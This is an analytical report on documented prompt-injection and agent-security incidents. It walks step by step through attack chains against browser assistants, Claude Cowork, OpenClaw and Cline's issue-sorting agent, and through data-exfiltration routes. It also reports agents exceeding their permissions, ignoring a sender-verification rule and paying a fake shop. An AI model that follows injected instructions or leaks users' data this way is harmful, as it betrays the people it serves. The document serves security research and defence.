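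Supabase's main advice was never to connect an agent directly to production data, the data of a live application. Developers should use a test database or an anonymised copy instead. This protects the secrets even if the model follows every hostile instruction, provided that the copy contains no working credentials. However, the assistant can then no longer show the latest tickets from real customers, as the developer in the demonstration asked. Supabase also planned tokens with permissions for particular tools and data, and a stricter mode for live projects.

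Supabase already offered a less drastic option, a read-only mode in which the assistant can query the database but can't change it. In this mode, the assistant could not have written the tokens into the ticket. The database enforces the limit regardless of the model's output, because the queries run under an account without write permission. Supabase recommends the mode in the connector's instructions, but developers have to switch it on. Even then, the assistant could still read the table of tokens and leak them by another route, such as an image in its answer.

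## Browser assistants steered by web pages: Comet, Atlas and Claude for Chrome

An assistant in a web browser can reach every site where its user is logged in, whereas a GitHub connector gives an assistant access only to a service the user chose. Comet, from the search company Perplexity, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas are complete browsers with an assistant in a side panel. Claude for Chrome is an extension that adds Anthropic's assistant to Google's browser. In all three, the user types a request, and the assistant opens and reads pages, clicks and types. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the agent as acting inside the browser "just as you would".

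Browser assistants therefore combine all three parts of the lethal trifecta, each in an extreme form. The untrusted content they read could come from anywhere on the web, and Anthropic points out that even an advertisement can contain hostile instructions. They can access private data in the user's accounts, from mail to medical records, and can send it out through any comment box, form or web address. The user never had to grant these permissions one by one, because she had already logged in to the sites for her own use.

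### Why the barrier between websites does not help

Most web pages contain scripts, small programs that run in the visitor's browser. Without the browser's same-origin policy, a script on a recipe site could read the bank account open in the next tab. The policy lets a script read data from another page only if both pages have the same origin, meaning the same scheme (such as http or https), host name and port number.

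The same-origin policy restricts scripts but not users. If a user copies a paragraph from her mail and pastes it into a public forum, the browser treats the transfer as intentional. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how an assistant can make the same transfer. The assistant handles private data on one page and keeps it in its history. It then opens a page on another site, which contains injected instructions to write the data into a comment or form. These instructions have the effect of a script, but the browser handles them as ordinary page text.

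An attacker can also make the assistant fetch private data that it has not yet read. When a user logs in, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each request so that the site recognises the user. The security company Trail of Bits tested several browser assistants and found that they reused these cookies automatically. Its *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that a hostile page could therefore make an assistant open a different site as the user and leak what it found there. In another test, a user asked for a summary of her Instagram direct messages, and one of the messages made the assistant collect the names of her contacts. Trail of Bits doesn't name the products, because their makers declined to coordinate on disclosure.

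Wang, Chen and colleagues measured how often Comet and Atlas carried private data from one page to another. They built imitation websites with ten kinds of private data, such as banking and insurance details, and five kinds of page that could receive the data. In each run, the user asked the agent to do an ordinary task on the private page, then another on the second page, which contained a prompt injection. A run counted as a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted. Atlas leaked data in 99 of 150 runs. Comet did so in 92 to 100 of 150, depending on which of three models it used.

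Those are high rates for text that the researchers wrote by hand and didn't refine through repeated trials. But the setup helped the attacker, since the agent had just handled the private data and didn't have to look for it. Atlas leaked in 29 of 30 runs when the second page was a Google Form but in only 12 of 30 when it was on GitHub, perhaps because a form that asks for personal details makes handing them over look like part of the task.

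### From a summary to a stolen account

The best-known demonstration on Comet dates from August 2025. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe how a request to summarise a web page could end with an attacker taking over the user's Perplexity account. They work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was developing a similar assistant. The attack had these stages:

1. The attacker posted a comment on the discussion site Reddit, with the instructions behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it.
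2. The user opened the discussion and clicked Comet's button for summarising the page. Comet gave the model part of the page, including the covered comment, without separating it from her request.
3. The assistant opened her account page at Perplexity and read her email address.
4. It began a new login with that address. She was already logged in, so the instructions directed it to a variant of Perplexity's web address that the browser treated as a separate site. Perplexity then emailed her a one-time code.
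5. The assistant opened her Gmail account, where she was also logged in, and read the code.
6. It replied to the attacker's comment with the email address and the code, which were all the attacker needed to log in as her.

The user did nothing after her click in the second stage. The Reddit reply exposed the data publicly, much as the pull request did in the GitHub demonstration. Access to her mailbox let the attacker take over her Perplexity account, because Perplexity accepted an emailed code as proof of identity.

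Summarising a Reddit discussion required none of this access. Chaikin and Sahib ask why a browser should be able to open a user's email when she has only asked for a summary. They recommend keeping such powers in a separate mode that users can't enter by accident.

Brave reported the Comet flaw to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Perplexity introduced a first fix two days later, but Brave found the next day that it was incomplete. By 13 August the flaw appeared to be fixed, and Brave published its findings on 20 August. Further testing then showed that Comet was still vulnerable to this kind of attack, so Brave reported the problem again.

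### A fake shop and a false bank

Attackers can exploit a browser assistant without prompt injection. In *Scamlexity*, also from 2025, Guardio, a company that sells protection against online fraud, tried old scams on Comet. It used an AI website builder to make a fake Walmart shop, opened it in Comet and told the assistant to buy an Apple Watch. The assistant added the watch to the basket, filled in the address and card details saved in the browser, and completed the order without asking for confirmation.

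That was the worst outcome, and it didn't happen every time. In some runs Comet became suspicious and refused, and in others it asked the user to complete the checkout. Guardio says it ran the test "multiple times" but gives neither the number of runs nor the number of purchases, so the test shows that Comet could pay a fraudulent shop, but not how often it did.

The user made the first mistake, since she was already on the fake site when she gave the order, as if she had followed a misleading advertisement. If she had then shopped there herself, she would have had several more chances to notice that something was wrong. She lost those chances by delegating, though a required confirmation before payment would have restored one.

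Guardio's second test was a phishing email that appeared to come from an investment manager at Wells Fargo but was sent from a new address at an unrelated mail service. It linked to a real phishing page that criminals had been running for several days. Comet marked the email as a task from the bank, opened the link, prompted the user to log in and helped fill in the form. The user saw neither the sender's address nor the link, and reached the page through an assistant they trusted.

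Only the third test contained a prompt injection. The page showed a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep automated programs out, which should have made the assistant stop and call the user. Invisible text on the page said that an AI could solve this particular captcha for the user by pressing a button. The assistant pressed it, and the browser downloaded a file, which was harmless in the test. Guardio had deliberately offered the assistant a quicker way to finish its task instead of using the usual order to ignore earlier instructions.

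Guardio also warned that a scammer with access to the same model could rehearse a scam until it worked, then use it on everyone who has that browser. NJIT's *Researchers Trick Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Into Phishing Scam* reports a later test in which Guardio led Comet into a phishing scam in under four minutes by exploiting the agent's reasoning about its own actions.

### An invitation that opened the user's files

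In 2026 the security company Zenity published a group of attacks called PleaseFix. One of them, described in *PerplexedBrowser*, began with a calendar invitation containing hidden instructions. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, the assistant followed the instructions, opened files on the user's computer and sent their contents to the attacker. The attack took less than a minute. A web page in an ordinary browser can't look through a visitor's files, but Comet's assistant could open them much as it opened pages.

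Comet produced internal safety warnings during the attack, but only after the data had left the computer. Zenity concludes that Comet had no safe way to abandon a task it had started.

A second attack targeted 1Password, which stores passwords in an encrypted vault. If the user had the 1Password browser extension installed and unlocked, the assistant could open the vault too, because it was working in the same browser. The Decoder reports that this allowed the researchers to take over the entire 1Password account.

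According to Particle.news' *Researchers Detail Calendar-Invite Hijacks in Agentic Browsers After Comet Fix*, Zenity reported the flaws on 22 October 2025 and Perplexity issued a fix on 23 January 2026. The researchers bypassed that fix, and another patch followed in February. TechRadar reports that Perplexity now blocks the agent from reading local files at all. Like Supabase's read-only mode, this limit doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Password vaults are less completely protected. The Decoder says some of the fixes are optional, which leaves the default configuration exposed.

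### A rigged puzzle and six failures

LayerX, another security company, showed that the problem extends beyond Comet. It tested Atlas, Comet, the Claude extension, and three less familiar browsers called Fellou, Genspark and Sigma, and all six gave away login credentials.

LayerX called the method BioShocking, after a video game whose hero has been conditioned to accept a false reality. The user asked the assistant to solve a puzzle on a web page. The puzzle accepted only wrong answers, such as two plus two making five, so the assistant learned that the usual rules didn't apply. It was then instructed to open another page of the game and copy its text. That page redirected the browser to the user's private work repository on GitHub, which contained credentials for logging in to other computers. The assistant copied the credentials and handed them over as the last step of the game.

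According to LayerX, a model that treats its task as a game applies the game's logic to everything it does. That may be right, but the redirect could also explain much of the result. The assistant had been told to open a page of the puzzle and may not have detected that it had been sent elsewhere. LayerX doesn't report testing the game and the redirect separately, or say how many attempts each product needed.

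LayerX sent its findings to the six companies between October 2025 and January 2026, and Mascellino (2026) covered them in June in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*. According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, Perplexity closed the report without acting on it, and Anthropic attempted a patch that failed. The makers of the other three browsers never replied.

### Other extensions that gave Claude orders

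Claude for Chrome has also had flaws in its own code, which controls whose requests the assistant accepts. VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks* describes one that let a hostile page send the assistant a prompt as soon as the user visited the page. Anthropic has fixed it.

A related flaw, which LayerX named ClaudeBleed, has lasted longer. Claude's extension takes requests from Anthropic's own website, claude.ai, but other extensions in the same browser can run scripts on that site. LayerX found that Claude's extension checked which site a message came from but not which program had sent it. A rogue extension with no special permissions could therefore give Claude any instruction, including instructions to act in Gmail, Google Drive or GitHub. LayerX reported the flaw on 27 April 2026, according to CyberScoop, and Anthropic released what LayerX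 considered a partial fix on 6 May.

After that fix, outside programs could start only nine tasks, all worded by Anthropic. In July, The Hacker News (2026) reported that another company, Manifold Security, had found that a rogue extension could start these tasks without the user by faking a click on claude.ai. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script, but Claude's extension didn't check. Three of the nine tasks read the user's Gmail, her latest Google document with its comments, and her calendar.

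By default, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything. If she had switched on "Act without asking", the task ran silently. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 under the default setting and 9.6 with "Act without asking" on.

This attack is narrower than the others. The victim must already have a rogue extension, and the attacker can't choose the assistant's instructions. The Hacker News also describes no step that sends the results to the attacker, so the demonstration shows unauthorised reading of the accounts but not a complete theft. The attack still very closely resembles Hardy's confused deputy.

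Manifold reported the forged click on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem, which "remains open pending a complete fix". The Hacker News unpacked the version released on 7 July and found the vulnerable code still there. Anthropic had not released a patch by 14 July.

### What the makers say about the remaining risk

None of the three companies has described prompt injection as a solved problem for browsers. In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams on the web, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas*. OpenAI uses an automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding it for success), to find weaknesses before criminals do. In one test, a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but an email planted by the attacker made it send her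 resignation to her chief executive. OpenAI then trained Atlas against such attacks. Perplexity has called prompt injection a "frontier" problem without a firm solution, according to techyes' *Ai browser cybersecurity problems*. Neither company appears to have published an attack success rate for its browser, so the results of Wang, Chen and colleagues are the nearest substitute.

Anthropic does publish attack success rates. In an earlier test of Claude for Chrome, an adaptive attacker, a program that tries and combines many techniques known to work, succeeded 1% of the time. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes even this rate as a meaningful risk. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios against Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released on 24 July 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists this browser test among those with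 adaptive attackers, and its results include the company's safeguards unless it states otherwise. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the previous Opus model.

Zero in 129 is a large improvement, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of attacks, it would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. Real attackers also repeat the attacks that work rather than choosing at random.

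Repeated attempts can make an attack much more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's figures for an older model, Opus 4.6, operating a computer through the screen, a task related to browsing but not the same. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%.

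Testing the model also can't detect a flaw in the software around it. Manifold's forged click worked with all three Anthropic models available in the side panel, because the extension accepted the request before the model received any input.

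## Assistants with access to a user's own files: Claude Cowork and OpenClaw

Claude Cowork and OpenClaw are designed to work with files on a user's computer, whereas users of Comet probably did not expect a browser to open theirs. Cowork, which Anthropic released as a research preview on 12 January 2026, is an agent for everyday office work. The user gives it a folder, and it works on the documents inside. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people install on their own computers or servers and connect to a language model. According to CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* (2026), owners often give it wide access to their files and to the command line, where it can run other programs.

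Researchers have extracted private data from both Claude Cowork and OpenClaw. PromptArmor did it by hiding instructions for Cowork in a document. Varonis sent an OpenClaw assistant the kind of emails that fool people, with nothing hidden in them.

### A loan estimate uploaded to a stranger's account

PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* appeared two days after Cowork's launch. The demonstration had these stages:

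1. The user gave Cowork a folder of confidential property documents, including appraisals and loan estimates.
2. She added a file that she had found online. It was a Word document posing as a Skill, a file of instructions that teaches Claude how to do a particular kind of task. PromptArmor had hidden further instructions in it, in white text too small to see.
3. She asked Cowork to analyse her files with the help of the Skill.
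4. Cowork followed the hidden instructions and uploaded the largest file available, a loan estimate, to the attacker's account at Anthropic.
5. The attacker opened the file in that account and asked Claude questions about it. It contained financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers.

Cowork did not ask the user to approve any of this. The upload appeared on her screen, but to see where the file was going, she would have had to expand a line about a running command and understand the command.

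Anthropic had prepared for a hostile document. Its *How we contain Claude across products* explains that Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can access the folder the user has chosen but almost nothing else on the user's computer. An allowlist also limits the addresses to which that code can send data. But the list has to include Anthropic's own API, the service through which programs use Claude, because Cowork can't work without it. Any customer can also upload files through the API, and a key, which works like a password, determines whose account receives them. PromptArmor had put the attacker's key in the hidden text, and the allowlist let the file through because the address was permitted.

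Superhuman's allowlist had a similar gap, since it permitted an address where anyone could create a form. Unlike the GitHub and Supabase attacks, the Cowork attack needed the user's permissions only to read the file. The assistant sent the file using the attacker's valid key, so limits on what the user's account could publish would not have stopped the attack.

Putting the malicious instructions in a Skill probably made PromptArmor's attack easier. A Skill consists of instructions, and the user had asked Claude to follow this one, so a model that ignored every instruction in a document could not have used it. PromptArmor points out that the malicious instructions could also have come from a web page or a connector, but both of its tests used documents that the user wanted Claude to follow. The main test ran on Claude Haiku, a small model. In the other, Claude Opus 4.5, which is more resistant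 to such attacks, uploaded customer records after a user building an AI tool gave it a malicious integration guide. PromptArmor doesn't report how many attempts either test took.

### A weakness that Anthropic already knew about

The security researcher Johann Rehberger had found this route in October 2025, before Cowork existed. *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes how a hostile document made Claude's chat product save the user's last conversation as a file and upload it to the attacker's account. The attack worked on the first attempt, but Claude then refused for a long time, apparently because a key in plain text looked suspicious. It complied again when Rehberger surrounded the instructions with harmless code. This fits Ye and colleagues' view that models rely on resemblance to familiar attacks.

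Rehberger reported the flaw on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report an hour later, classing the flaw as a model safety issue that its security programme did not cover. On 30 October it acknowledged its error and confirmed that the programme did cover such flaws. It had still not fixed the flaw when it released Cowork, which inherited it.

PromptArmor published its findings without waiting for a fix because Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and left users to manage it. Anthropic advised users to keep sensitive files away from Cowork and to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. PromptArmor quotes Willison's objection that it isn't fair to ask this of people who don't program. Cowork is intended for office workers, and the advice to withhold sensitive files was also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's suggestion that they use it to organise their desktops.

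Apostol (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, reported on 16 January that Anthropic planned to update the virtual machine. In the new design, a program inside the virtual machine intercepts every request to Anthropic's API and passes on only those that carry the token issued to that machine, which blocks requests that use an attacker's key. The program also blocks an option that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from another address. Anthropic put the check on the user's side because its servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer. Rehberger had suggested a similar fix in October, restricting Claude to the logged-in user's account.

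Anthropic gives no date for the repair, but InfoQ (2026) described it in July, so Anthropic must have made it in the six months after PromptArmor's report.

The fix blocks this exfiltration route even when hidden text fools the model. Anthropic now treats each allowlist entry as permission to use every function available at that address, which is much harder to review than a list of trusted names. Rehberger thought similar uploads might be possible through other sites permitted in Claude's chat product, where the default allowlist included services for downloading software.

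A permitted action can be used to leak files, just as a permitted address can. In May, Willison (2026) reported in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that Microsoft's similarly named Copilot Cowork could send email to the user's own inbox without approval. When the user opened such a message, images in it could leak links for downloading files from the user's cloud storage without a login.

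### Four emails to an OpenClaw assistant

Varonis' *Phishing for Lobsters* (9 June 2026) describes tests of an OpenClaw assistant that handled a Gmail inbox in a business account. Varonis filled the mailbox with realistic but invented material, including cloud credentials, customer records, calendar invitations and conversations with colleagues. One agent read each incoming email and planned a response, and another carried out the plan using a web browser, the command line and Google's office services. The assistant could therefore search the mailbox and send replies on its own.

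Varonis ran four scenarios with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 under two sets of standing instructions. One set covered only productivity. The other added a section on email safety, with directions to be cautious of phishing and to verify senders before acting on their requests.

| Email | Productivity instructions only | With email safety section | What the attacker obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
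| "Dan", the team lead, needs access to a test system during an emergency | Sent the credentials | Sent the credentials | Cloud access keys, database passwords and logins for internal computers |
| A colleague working from home needs this week's customer list | Sent the list | Sent the list | Records of 247 business customers |
| An offer of a $100 gift card, with a link to a phishing page | Opened the page and entered invented details, then refused to continue | Refused at once | No real credentials |
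| A request to sign in to a timesheet service through Google | Stopped before granting access | Stopped before granting access | No access to the account |

The invented customer records included names, email addresses, telephone numbers, contract dates and about $1.28 million in monthly revenue. A real company would have lost the same kinds of information to one short email.

"Dan" wrote from an outside Gmail address, not a company one. The assistant had an explicit instruction to verify senders, and it acknowledged in its reasoning afterwards that it had broken the rule. Varonis says it put solving the emergency ahead of checking who had written. Urgency can't be the whole explanation, because the casual request for the customer list also worked.

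The assistant was also able to investigate. The timesheet service was a malicious application that Varonis had registered with Google, and the sign-in page was Google's real one. Before agreeing, the assistant worked out where the sign-in would lead, visited that address and judged it suspicious. Comparing Dan's address with the one in the company's records would have been much easier. The assistant seems to have investigated the login request because it was strange, but to have helped Dan without checking his address because he appeared to be a colleague.

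Varonis concludes that agents are already better than many people at spotting fake login pages and suspicious links, but worse at noticing when a colleague behaves oddly. Its tests partly support the contrast between the two kinds of deception, but not the comparison with people, because no people took them. Varonis doesn't say how often it repeated each scenario. It reports that GPT-5.4 was more reluctant than Gemini to enter data on outside sites, but that both were susceptible to attackers posing as colleagues.

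### Whether a filter could catch an ordinary request

Varonis calls its method "agent phishing" and distinguishes it from indirect prompt injection, though it concedes that a request for credentials is a kind of instruction. Dan's email was a prompt injection under a broad definition, because a model read a stranger's instruction and followed it. The distinction is still useful because a filter has to look for different evidence of each attack.

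The document in the Cowork attack contained invisible text, somebody else's key, and an order to upload a file, which the user had never mentioned. A filter could reasonably treat any of these as a warning sign. Dan's email had none. The real Dan might send the same words during a real emergency, and then the assistant should perhaps help him. The email was fraudulent only because somebody else had written it, which a filter can't determine from the wording.

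A filter that looks for hidden instructions would therefore have nothing to detect in either of the emails that worked. A broader filter that held every message mentioning passwords or keys would have caught Dan's, but also any genuine request of the same kind. The email requesting the customer list would be harder to catch, since it resembled, according to Varonis, the sort of request employees handle every week. Microsoft's classifier had the same difficulty with EchoLeak.

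Filters can block some attacks written in visible text. In a simulation by CrowdStrike, an OpenClaw assistant answered newcomers' questions on a Discord chat server. An attacker posted a plainly worded message in a public channel, and the assistant copied the moderators' private conversations into that channel. When CrowdStrike repeated the test with its own filter, the filter blocked the message. But the message was obviously meant for a machine, and it requested text from nearly every channel on the server. An ordinary member would have had little reason to write it, which made it easier to recognise as an attack. CrowdStrike sells the filter and reports only this one scenario.

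An internal exercise at Anthropic is closer to Varonis's emails. In February 2026 a researcher there emailed an employee a prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Most of the prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step had Claude read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The employee ran it. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 repetitions. Anthropic explains that its model-level defences depend on what the user wants, and because the user had entered these instructions, a classifier had "nothing anomalous" to catch. The researcher deceived the employee first, whereas Varonis deceived the assistant directly, but in both cases the request looked like normal work from a trusted source.

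Anthropic's approach is to keep credentials out of the assistant's reach and block data from being sent to unapproved addresses. Varonis recommends similar limits for email. An assistant could need a person's approval before it first writes to a new address, and it could have access to much less data when handling a message from outside the company than one from a verified colleague. Software can enforce both rules without judging whether an email is convincing. The rules would protect less if the attacker had taken over the real Dan's account, because his address would pass the check.

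Varonis writes that the fixes that worked in its tests were "architectural rather than prompt-based", but it reports results only for the email safety section, which is part of the prompt. That section changed the outcome for the gift card but not for either of the emails that obtained data.

### Six thousand emails without a leak

In another test, by contrast, attackers failed to make an OpenClaw assistant leak secrets. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge to make an assistant called Fiu reveal a file of secrets by email. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 messages. Some invented emergencies or compliance audits, and one posed as an OpenClaw administrator.

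Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had trained to resist prompt injection, so the model may explain much of the difference. Fiu's instructions were also stricter. Varonis told its assistant to verify senders, which left the model to decide how much checking was enough. Irarrázaval told Fiu never to reveal credentials because of an email, whoever sent it, and not to reply to emails, although it was able to.

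Such a rule hardly limited Fiu's usefulness, because Fiu had almost no real work to do. An assistant that serves a company has to send some private information to some of the people who request it. The attacks were also numerous enough to alert Fiu, which recorded in its memory after about 500 emails that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. Obvious attacks made it treat other emails in the same batch with more suspicion, so Irarrázaval began processing each one separately. A criminal who sends a company one email about a customer list gives its assistant no such warning. The challenge is good evidence that a strong model with an absolute rule can protect a particular secret, but it doesn't show how the same model would have answered Dan in a mailbox used for real work.

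### Attacks on OpenClaw users in the wild

There appears to be no confirmed public case of an OpenClaw user losing data or money because the agent followed instructions hidden in an email or web page. In February 2026 CrowdStrike reported an attempt. A public post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, contained a prompt injection meant to empty cryptocurrency wallets. CrowdStrike names no victim and doesn't say whether any agent followed the instructions.

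Attacks through OpenClaw's skills are much better documented. Skills are packages of instructions, like Claude's, that anyone can publish on a marketplace called ClawHub. The AI Incident Database's *OpenClaw users* lists three incidents that harmed OpenClaw's users or people close to them. Only one, which involved malicious skills, had an outside attacker. The other two arose from agents' own mistakes, such as an attempt to delete an owner's email. The security company Bitdefender judged about 17% of the skills in a February 2026 sample to be malicious.

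Trend Micro, another security company, examined 39 skills that directed the agent to install a supposedly necessary program from a website. The program was a version of Atomic Stealer, which criminals use to steal passwords, documents and cryptocurrency wallets from Mac computers. The agent recognised the trick and stopped when it ran on Claude Opus 4.5, but with OpenAI's older GPT-4o it either installed the program silently or kept prompting the user to do so. The malware then displayed a fake password prompt. Users who would never download a program from an unknown site might well agree to it if their own assistant said a task required it.

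In this case, real attackers distributed working malware and used text to steer the agent. But the owner had installed that text as instructions, so the attack resembles a malicious app as much as a hostile email. Trend Micro doesn't report how many people lost data.

ClawHub began scanning skills for malware after the first reports, but Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, found five malicious skills still available between February and May 2026. Two delivered malware that steals data, and a third had a file too large for many scanners to process. The other two made money through actions agents can normally take. One made agents recommend financial products through links that earned its publisher a commission. The other had agents pay cryptocurrency into its operator's wallet. The operator bought a new token cheaply before giving the agents any, and could then sell at a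 profit once outsiders mistook the agents' activity for real demand. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. A scanner that looks for malicious code can easily miss an instruction to make a payment, just as a filter for hidden instructions can easily miss Dan's email.

One OpenClaw agent gave away about $450,000 after reading a stranger's message, but its owner denies that this was an attack. *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by pashpashpash, describes an agent with a cryptocurrency wallet, a Twitter account and permission to do as it liked. It had started sending small gifts to people who begged from it. One of them told what the owner calls a made-up story about an uncle with tetanus and asked for about $320. The agent bought roughly $300 worth of tokens to send, then transferred everything in the wallet. A crash had erased its record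 that the wallet already held 52 million tokens, so it mistook the whole balance for its latest purchase. The story may have led the agent to pay this stranger, but nearly all of the loss resulted from the missing record.

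## An issue-sorting agent and a stolen publishing key: Cline, February 2026

On 17 February 2026 somebody used a stolen key to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source coding assistant. That version installed OpenClaw on the computers of people who downloaded it. The thief probably got the key through another AI agent, which Cline's maintainers had set up to sort incoming issues on GitHub. Developers had started the assistants themselves in the GitHub and Supabase demonstrations, but this agent ran unattended whenever a stranger posted an issue.

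### What the sorting agent could reach

Projects on GitHub can automate routine work with GitHub Actions, which runs a prepared series of steps, called a workflow, whenever a chosen event occurs. GitHub runs the steps on a temporary computer, which it then discards. Teams use workflows to test proposed changes and publish new versions, and many now include an AI agent as a step. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper report in *When an AI agent came knocking* that more than 10,000 public workflows use Anthropic's ready-made step for running Claude Code.

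Cline added such a workflow on 21 December 2025. Whenever someone opened an issue, it started Claude to analyse the issue and write a first response. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the workflow accepted issues from any GitHub user and let Claude run commands on the temporary computer. It also copied each issue's title straight into Claude's prompt.

On paper the workflow could do little damage. It had permission to read the code, which was public anyway, and to write on issues. It could not change the code, and it had no access to the keys with which Cline published new versions. The security researcher Adnan Khan worked out how an attacker could reach those keys regardless. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, describes these stages:

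1. The attacker opens an issue whose title resembles a technical notice that Claude needs to install a helper program before it can continue.
2. Claude installs the program. The package contains code that runs automatically during installation, so Claude has no chance to inspect it, and the attacker now controls the temporary computer.
3. The attacker's code plants altered files in the project's cache, where workflows keep downloaded components to avoid fetching them again on every run.
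4. That night, a different workflow, which publishes an early version of Cline, takes the altered files from the cache and runs them. This workflow does hold the publishing keys, and the attacker's code copies them.

The third stage works because all workflows on a project's main branch share one cache, even those that don't use it. The agent's workflow couldn't overwrite existing files there, but it could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the older files, then add replacements with the same names. This became easier on 20 November 2025, a month before Cline set up the agent, when GitHub began clearing overfull caches immediately instead of once a day.

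Khan tested the injection on a copy of Cline's repository using his own Anthropic account. Claude Opus 4.5, the model Cline used, installed the package in every attempt.

Cline's test and finished releases were also separate in name only, because a key meant for nightly test versions could publish the finished versions that users installed. Cline published its command-line program through npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, and its editor extensions through two marketplaces. npm ties a key to the package, and the marketplaces tie it to the publisher. Cline used the same package and the same publisher for both kinds of release.

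Unlike Hardy's compiler, which misused a permission it held, Cline's agent never had permission to publish anything. But it could write to a cache from which a more powerful program took its files. Someone reviewing the agent's permissions would have found the list short and reassuring, because it covered what the workflow could do to the repository and left out the cache. Cline now says that letting a model run commands in a build system while it reads strangers' text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning the ability to run commands there.

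### From the report to the release

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He tried three more times over the next five weeks, once by messaging Cline's chief executive, and received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes, stopped using the cache in workflows that publish releases, and began replacing its keys.

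Cline replaced the marketplace keys, but for npm it deleted the wrong key and left the exposed one working. It checked npm's management page, which showed no active keys but didn't list the exposed one. On 10 February an anonymous sender told Khan that they had working keys for npm and for Open VSX, one of the two marketplaces, and Khan forwarded the warning. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every old key and that nobody had published an unauthorised release. But the exposed npm key still worked, and somebody used it six days later.

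Version 2.3.0 appeared on npm at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity flagged it 14 minutes later. Cline's automated system had published earlier releases with a cryptographic record of where they were built, but this one came from an ordinary user account and had no such record. The unauthorised release had been live for about eight hours when Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and revoked the right key.

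The automated system made the release look odd but could not prevent it, because npm also still accepted the old kind of key. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), advises projects to disable publishing with the old kind of key when they adopt the new method. Cline has since done so, and it now tests whether a revoked key still works instead of relying on a management page.

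### What the release did

The release differed from the previous version in its version number and one added step, which installed OpenClaw. Cline compared the files and found the program itself byte-for-byte identical. It reports that nobody accessed user data and that the editor extensions, which have many more users, were unaffected.

Accounts differ on how dangerous the unwanted copy of OpenClaw was. Likhith describes a background service that survives restarts and gives an attacker lasting access to the computer. Plate says that installing the package neither installs nor starts that service, and rates the overall impact as low. The added step only installed the package, which fits Plate's account better, so most people probably had an idle program on their disk. Likhith also mentions a critical vulnerability in OpenClaw, but it affected versions released before the end of January, and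 the Cline release fetched the latest one.

The widely repeated figure of about 4,000 downloads comes from StepSecurity. It doesn't measure the number of victims, because automated build systems also download packages and one computer can do so several times. The figure was also not unusually high. The security company Socket, in a report collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, puts Cline's normal traffic at around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 in eight hours. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* later reported the figure as roughly 4,000 developers' systems, which assumes that every download went to a different machine. Microsoft, which can observe installations on many computers, saw only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw that day.

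Cline's security advisory rated the incident as low severity. That fairly describes the harm, but the harm was low because whoever used the stolen key chose to install a legitimate program. The same key could have delivered malware to the same machines. Theft of the marketplace keys would have been worse, as Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) points out, because the extension had more than five million installations and many editors update extensions automatically. Anyone who stole those keys in January could have used them until 9 February. Cline checked every release from that period and found no sign that anyone did.

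### How good the evidence is for the prompt injection

Cline confirms that someone else published a release with its stolen key, but how the thief obtained the key is less certain. The post-mortem describes what an attacker could have done through the sorting agent, and then the release, but cites no record of the theft itself.

Khan continued to monitor Cline's public build logs after reporting the flaw. Between 31 January and 3 February, the nightly release workflow failed several times in a distinctive way. Khan had earlier published a tool for demonstrating cache attacks, which causes this kind of failure when something goes wrong. He concluded that someone had apparently poisoned Cline's cache, perhaps with his tool. He wrote that it was unclear whether they had started with the issue-sorting agent, "but it is the most obvious path".

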